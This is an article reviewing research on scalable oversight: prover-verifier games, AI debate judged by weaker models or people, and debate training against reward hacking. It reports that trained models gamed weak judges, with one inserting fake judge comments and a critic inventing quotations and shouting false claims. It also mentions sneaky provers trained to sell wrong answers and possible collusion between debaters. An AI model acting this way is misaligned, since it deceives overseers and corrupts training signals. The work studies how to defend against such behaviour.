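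Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three difficult tests after learning from this teacher, compared with 46.6% after learning from polished versions of reasoning by far larger models. A student with 32 billion parameters improved from 53.2% to 73.2% with the small teacher, and to 71.5% with the larger models' reasoning. A model can therefore write useful lessons about problems it might not be able to solve, if it is given the solutions.

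### Training a strong model so that a weaker one can check it

A weaker party may only need to check an answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed that training can make checking harder. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, it became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions as on the original model's.

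The researchers' remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. It repeats two steps:

- The verifier trains to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The prover trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

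The next verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

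The prover became clearer but less accurate, a loss that the researchers call the legibility tax. It kept only about half of the improvement that training for correctness alone had produced. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the clearer prover and 80% with training for correctness alone.

The size of the gap between prover and verifier mattered too. The game worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed these failures.

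Kim and Lee tried to prevent the loss of accuracy that occurs when a model is trained to write solutions a weak verifier can check. They trained one model only to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form the verifier could check, without changing the answers. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using separate models, because the ordinary prover lost much more accuracy here than in the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

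Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could recognise right answers, not whether they became better at solving problems. Most participants could probably have solved the school mathematics problems with more time, so the 45-second limit was only a rough substitute for a gap in ability. Training with this method also requires problems with known answers, which will be scarce in fields where machines surpass all human experts.

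### What carries over to people

Distilled students take tests on new problems without help, so their gains count as transfer. But distillation is closer to practice than to explanation. Training changes a student's weights a little at a time, over thousands of examples. A person who spent five minutes on each of 7,500 worked solutions would need 625 hours to go through them once. Students also lose abilities in ways people usually do not. After training on the original mathematical reasoning, the Qwen student in Luo and colleagues' experiment fell from 87% to 67% on a test of school science.

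*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) came closer to testing explanation, because it did not change the small models' weights. Two small models were given the opening parts of solutions by 12 reasoning models and had to finish the problems. The most accurate reasoning model, at 81%, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped. The study reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, but the overall rankings of the 12 models give only about −0.17, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy does not predict helpfulness. Several models with concise reasoning also ranked low, perhaps because, like human experts, they left out steps that a weaker reader needs. The small models received help with the problem they were solving, so the study did not measure transfer to other problems.

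Text that teaches a model well may be hard for people to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained four student models to answer questions about the timing of events. Three of them learned most from DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning and less from short summaries, but people rated their understanding of the summaries at 4.55 out of 5 and of the original reasoning at 3.46. These ratings measure how clear people found the text, not how much they learned from it. The paper also cites experiments, including *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), in which students improved after training on correct final answers paired with incorrect reasoning, material from which a person could hardly learn to reason.

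In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Small models may therefore be better substitutes for human checkers than for human learners, although the evidence comes from very few experiments.

The difference matters because developers have begun to train AI tutors on simulated students. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutoring model for how much a simulated student learns. It also warns that language models lack the working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions of human learners. A tutor could become very good at teaching simulated students without learning to notice when a person is confused or about to give up.

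## Experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger debaters

In the prover-verifier game, a weak model checked the work of one strong model. Debate adds a second strong model that argues against the first. The theorem supporting debate assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, so only experiments can show how well real judges do.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong model or person argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. Researchers then measure how often the judge chooses the right answer. A high score shows that judges can recognise right answers with help. Only one of the studies below came close to testing whether judges could then answer a new question alone.

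### Stories that the judge could not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, most of them science fiction of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers who had read a story to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three short quotations. Then 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story.

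*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges do better when each side also replies to the other's argument. The 16 judges, picked for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

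These judges could search the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from their judges, who knew only what the debaters told them. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

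When AI models did the arguing, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). The judges also thought the models were poor at answering their opponents, rating them 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others in which weaker models judged questions about stories they could not see. The judges were right 76% of the time when they heard debaters trained to persuade, and 54% of the time without a debate.

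Later that year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and science questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and most of the benefit disappeared. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

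### Missing facts and missing skill

A debater can give a judge missing information much more easily than missing skill. If two grandmasters disagree about who is winning a chess game, a beginner who can see the board has all the facts but still has to judge claims about what would happen eight moves later.

When the story is hidden, the judge lacks only information. The judge could answer most of the questions after reading the story, and a debater can fill the gap by quoting the decisive sentence. This also fits the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where the quotations helped and the arguments did not. Opposing advocates seem to be good at finding evidence, which would help a supervisor who has no time to read a million lines of an AI system's records. But the hidden-story experiments provide little evidence about judges who have all the evidence and cannot follow the reasoning.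 The studies from 2026 mostly concern judges of this second kind.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, answers a problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its answer. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids.

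The researchers needed a score that would not reward a judge for accepting everything. They calculated, separately for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts,

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m)

where h is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, f the number of times it wrongly gave it, and m the number of times it should have given it but did not. The final score, macro-F1, is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

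| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge worked through the problem itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
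| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but it remained significant. The size of the capability gap does not explain which judges benefited. The first pair and the gpt-oss pair are each about nine points apart in the share of problems they solve, but of these two, debate helped only the judge in the first pair.

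According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In both pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The last column of the table, which covers cases where the judge reached the right verdict, suggests that the gpt-oss judge largely stopped doing its own checking once it had a critic. It summarised the critic's objection as if it were a witness's statement.

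Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The explanation still makes sense, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has nothing to teach, and a judge who does not check the critic's claims will not catch the wrong ones.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. The three judges that improved accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the research, explains that this matters for training because rewarding a model for a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning.

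Rounds after the first critique added almost nothing, since the three judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when the researchers removed the rebuttals. On the programming tasks, judges still did worse with two consultants than with debate, so the benefit of debate did not come just from having more text to read.

But these critics had no reason to deceive anyone, since they were free to agree with the proposer and nobody rewarded them for winning. After hearing them, the successful judges scored within three points of the critics, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion without a judge. The purpose of a judge is to protect against a critic that may be dishonest, and this experiment included no such critic.

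### Debaters who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative to debate. They collected 620 graduate-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

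| What the judge had | Correct |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Exactly one of the two answers was right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. The debates therefore helped these judges only by narrowing the choice to two answers. The judges would have done better if they had read the two models' arguments separately.

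Cooperation did better, but mostly because it made the judge unnecessary. Suppose that both models end up agreeing on the right answer in a share T of cases and never agree in a share D, and that the judge picks the right answer in a share q of those disagreements. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is

T + qD

Debaters cannot concede, so T is 0, D is 1 and the outcome depends entirely on the judge. In the cooperative version, D never exceeded 4% on any set of questions, so even a perfect judge could have scored only about two points higher than one who tossed a coin. GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, including those where they had agreed on a wrong answer.

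The judges could have scored slightly higher than the cooperative score by ignoring the discussion and always siding with the better model in each pair, whose initial answer was right in 64.6% of cases on average. They would need to know which model was better, but they could learn this from a record of past answers.

Jiang and colleagues report that cooperation helps most when the judge is weak. With one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. They suggest that stronger judges can learn something useful from watching experts argue. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from only 367 questions, so differences of three or four points could easily be chance. The researchers also ranked the judges separately on each set of questions, and on one set they ranked GPT-4o-mini below Gemma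 because it had solved 31 of 126 questions and Gemma had solved 33.

The procedure also depends on the experts being honest. If both models colluded to mislead this judge, they would almost always succeed, whereas in a debate at least one of them has an incentive to object.

### What people gained from reading debates

All of these judges were models, but Carro and colleagues also collected 507 decisions from people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancies, it argued for one statement and the participant could ask questions.

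Among the 92 people who read a debate about the same question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who had a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below 50%, so part of its rise could have come from guessing again. Its final score, 53 right out of 92, is also not clearly better than chance, since random guessing would score at least that high about 9% of the time. The changes of mind are better evidence, because 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, four or fewer of the 23 switches would have been to the wrong statement only about 0.1% of the time. After a consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

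The debates seem to have moved people towards the truth. The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker, because the two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, a little more than one standard error.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. The table shows models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
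|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the first and last changes were statistically significant. Most of the models could probably already answer from their training, so they had little to gain, while one of the two debaters was arguing against the right answer. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, lost all of its initial knowledge. The participants knew less about these subjects than most of the models, so they mainly lacked information. Their improvement resembles the results with hidden stories more than the case of a beginner judging grandmasters.

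Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which some theorists had proposed as a protection against debaters who exploit a judge's errors. When they combined people's answers into groups of three by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Discussion among people produced no further gain. The researchers also tested panels of seven AI judges that they had told to hold true or false beliefs. Panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1% after a discussion, which was not a significant change, while panels drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had invented personalities, so the variety of models may not explain the improvement. But the result fits the theoretical point that a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes.

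### A test on a related question

In one version of the experiment, 89 other participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a test of teaching. For example, a participant might first say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them, then read a debate about it. The next question would be whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer.

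Participants got 50.6% of the first questions right and 58.4% of the second. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", but their data do not establish this. When they tested whether the second score was better than chance, the p-value was 1.0 after correction for the number of tests they had run. The correction is severe, and a p-value of 1.0 does not mean that there was no effect. But even without the correction, random guessing would produce at least 52 correct answers out of 89 about 7% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the second score runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

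They also argue that people who answered the related question did about as well as those who answered the question they had read about (58.4% against 57.6%). But the interval for that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. People who answered the original question finished less than eight points above chance, so the results are compatible with the whole benefit disappearing on the related question.

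The rise of eight points is also hard to interpret because the two scores come from different questions, and the second set may have been easier. A control group that answered the second set without reading a debate would have tested this. If that group scored 50%, detecting a difference of this size four times out of five would have required about 550 people in each group.

The pattern within the group is at least consistent with transfer. Among the 48 people who began with a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft, correct answers rose from 15 to 23. Among the 41 who began with the true belief, they went from 30 to 29. If the effect is real, debate corrected a false belief and people drew a conclusion from the correction. That would be genuine but modest learning, and it would not make anyone better at judging claims about a technology the debaters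 had not mentioned.

### Training models to win debates

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the experiments above used models that had not been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had models practise against copies of themselves on questions about stories the judge could not see. This raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Michael explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they first had to train a better judge, because the earlier one had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. With the new judge, debate was the only procedure they tested in which stronger debaters led to significantly better verdicts.

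Training creates a new danger called reward hacking, in which a model rewarded by a judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

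In the ordinary version, the model, playing "Alice", wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted the answer as correct. In the debate version, the same model also played "Bob", who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy also held up for much longer.

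| Source of the reward | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small, although it closes 45% of the gap to training with the correct answers. Keeping that accuracy is more useful, because on real tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when Alice had peaked and stop there.

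In some runs, the researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward by attacking them and learned to do so. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and made false claims in capital letters. Giving Alice an extra turn to reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though she answered in much the same style. In early runs without a length limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers had to restrict him to between 50 and 150 words. This limit may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors.

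In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only Alice's ability to write solutions and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob's honesty would matter only if it affected Alice. They are less comfortable with his use of capital letters, because a judge who responds to them may miss real flaws.

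In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with rewards based on the correct answers. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict. A model can therefore learn to recognise the truth much faster than it learns to persuade a weaker model of it. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or was too inconsistent, for Bob to learn what worked.

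It is unclear how much training the critic needs. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside Alice gave no benefit. The research group Arcadia Alignment found nearly the opposite in 2026 using best-of-N, in which a model writes many answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge likes best. This takes less computation than training. On programming problems, choosing answers this way lowered their accuracy. Showing the judge a critique of each answer reversed the effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques added almost no further benefit. Best-of-N can find only tricks that the model already produces occasionally, while training can gradually build up new ones. The main results also come from only 28 questions, so they do not settle how much training the critic needs.

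Other training experiments have gone worse. Kenton and colleagues cite similar work on easier mathematics problems in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, the variant that rewards a prover for catching an estimator's errors. Despite a proof that honesty is a winning strategy, the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or fell into exchanges that conveyed no information.

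### When listening leads to the truth and when it only persuades

Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy is one way to tell whether they learned something or were only persuaded. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had a consultancy became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. More confident people were also right more often after a debate. Of everyone who had read a debate about the question they answered, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

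In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues found something similar with claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views and judges with sceptical ones were both more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultancy, where they heard a single adviser, and by 9.9% with a debate, where they also heard an opponent.

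However, hearing an opposing debater is not enough to help a weak judge. The small models in the study by Jiang and colleagues heard a strong case for the right answer in every debate and still did no better than chance. The judges that improved in the study by Elasky and colleagues worked through the problems themselves and tested the critic's objections, such as a claim that a program would fail on a particular input. For them, a good objection resembled a certificate because it was easier to check than to find. A much weaker judge may be able to use a quotation, a counterexample or a missing fact that a debater supplies. But if the judge cannot check the reasoning in dispute, it has to rely on tone, length or the number of experts who agree, and training will teach debaters to exploit all three.

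Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, to find out which situation applies. Developers can do this for programming and mathematics, where they know the answers. For questions that no person can answer, they would have to assume that a judge who checked carefully on the known problems will still do so.
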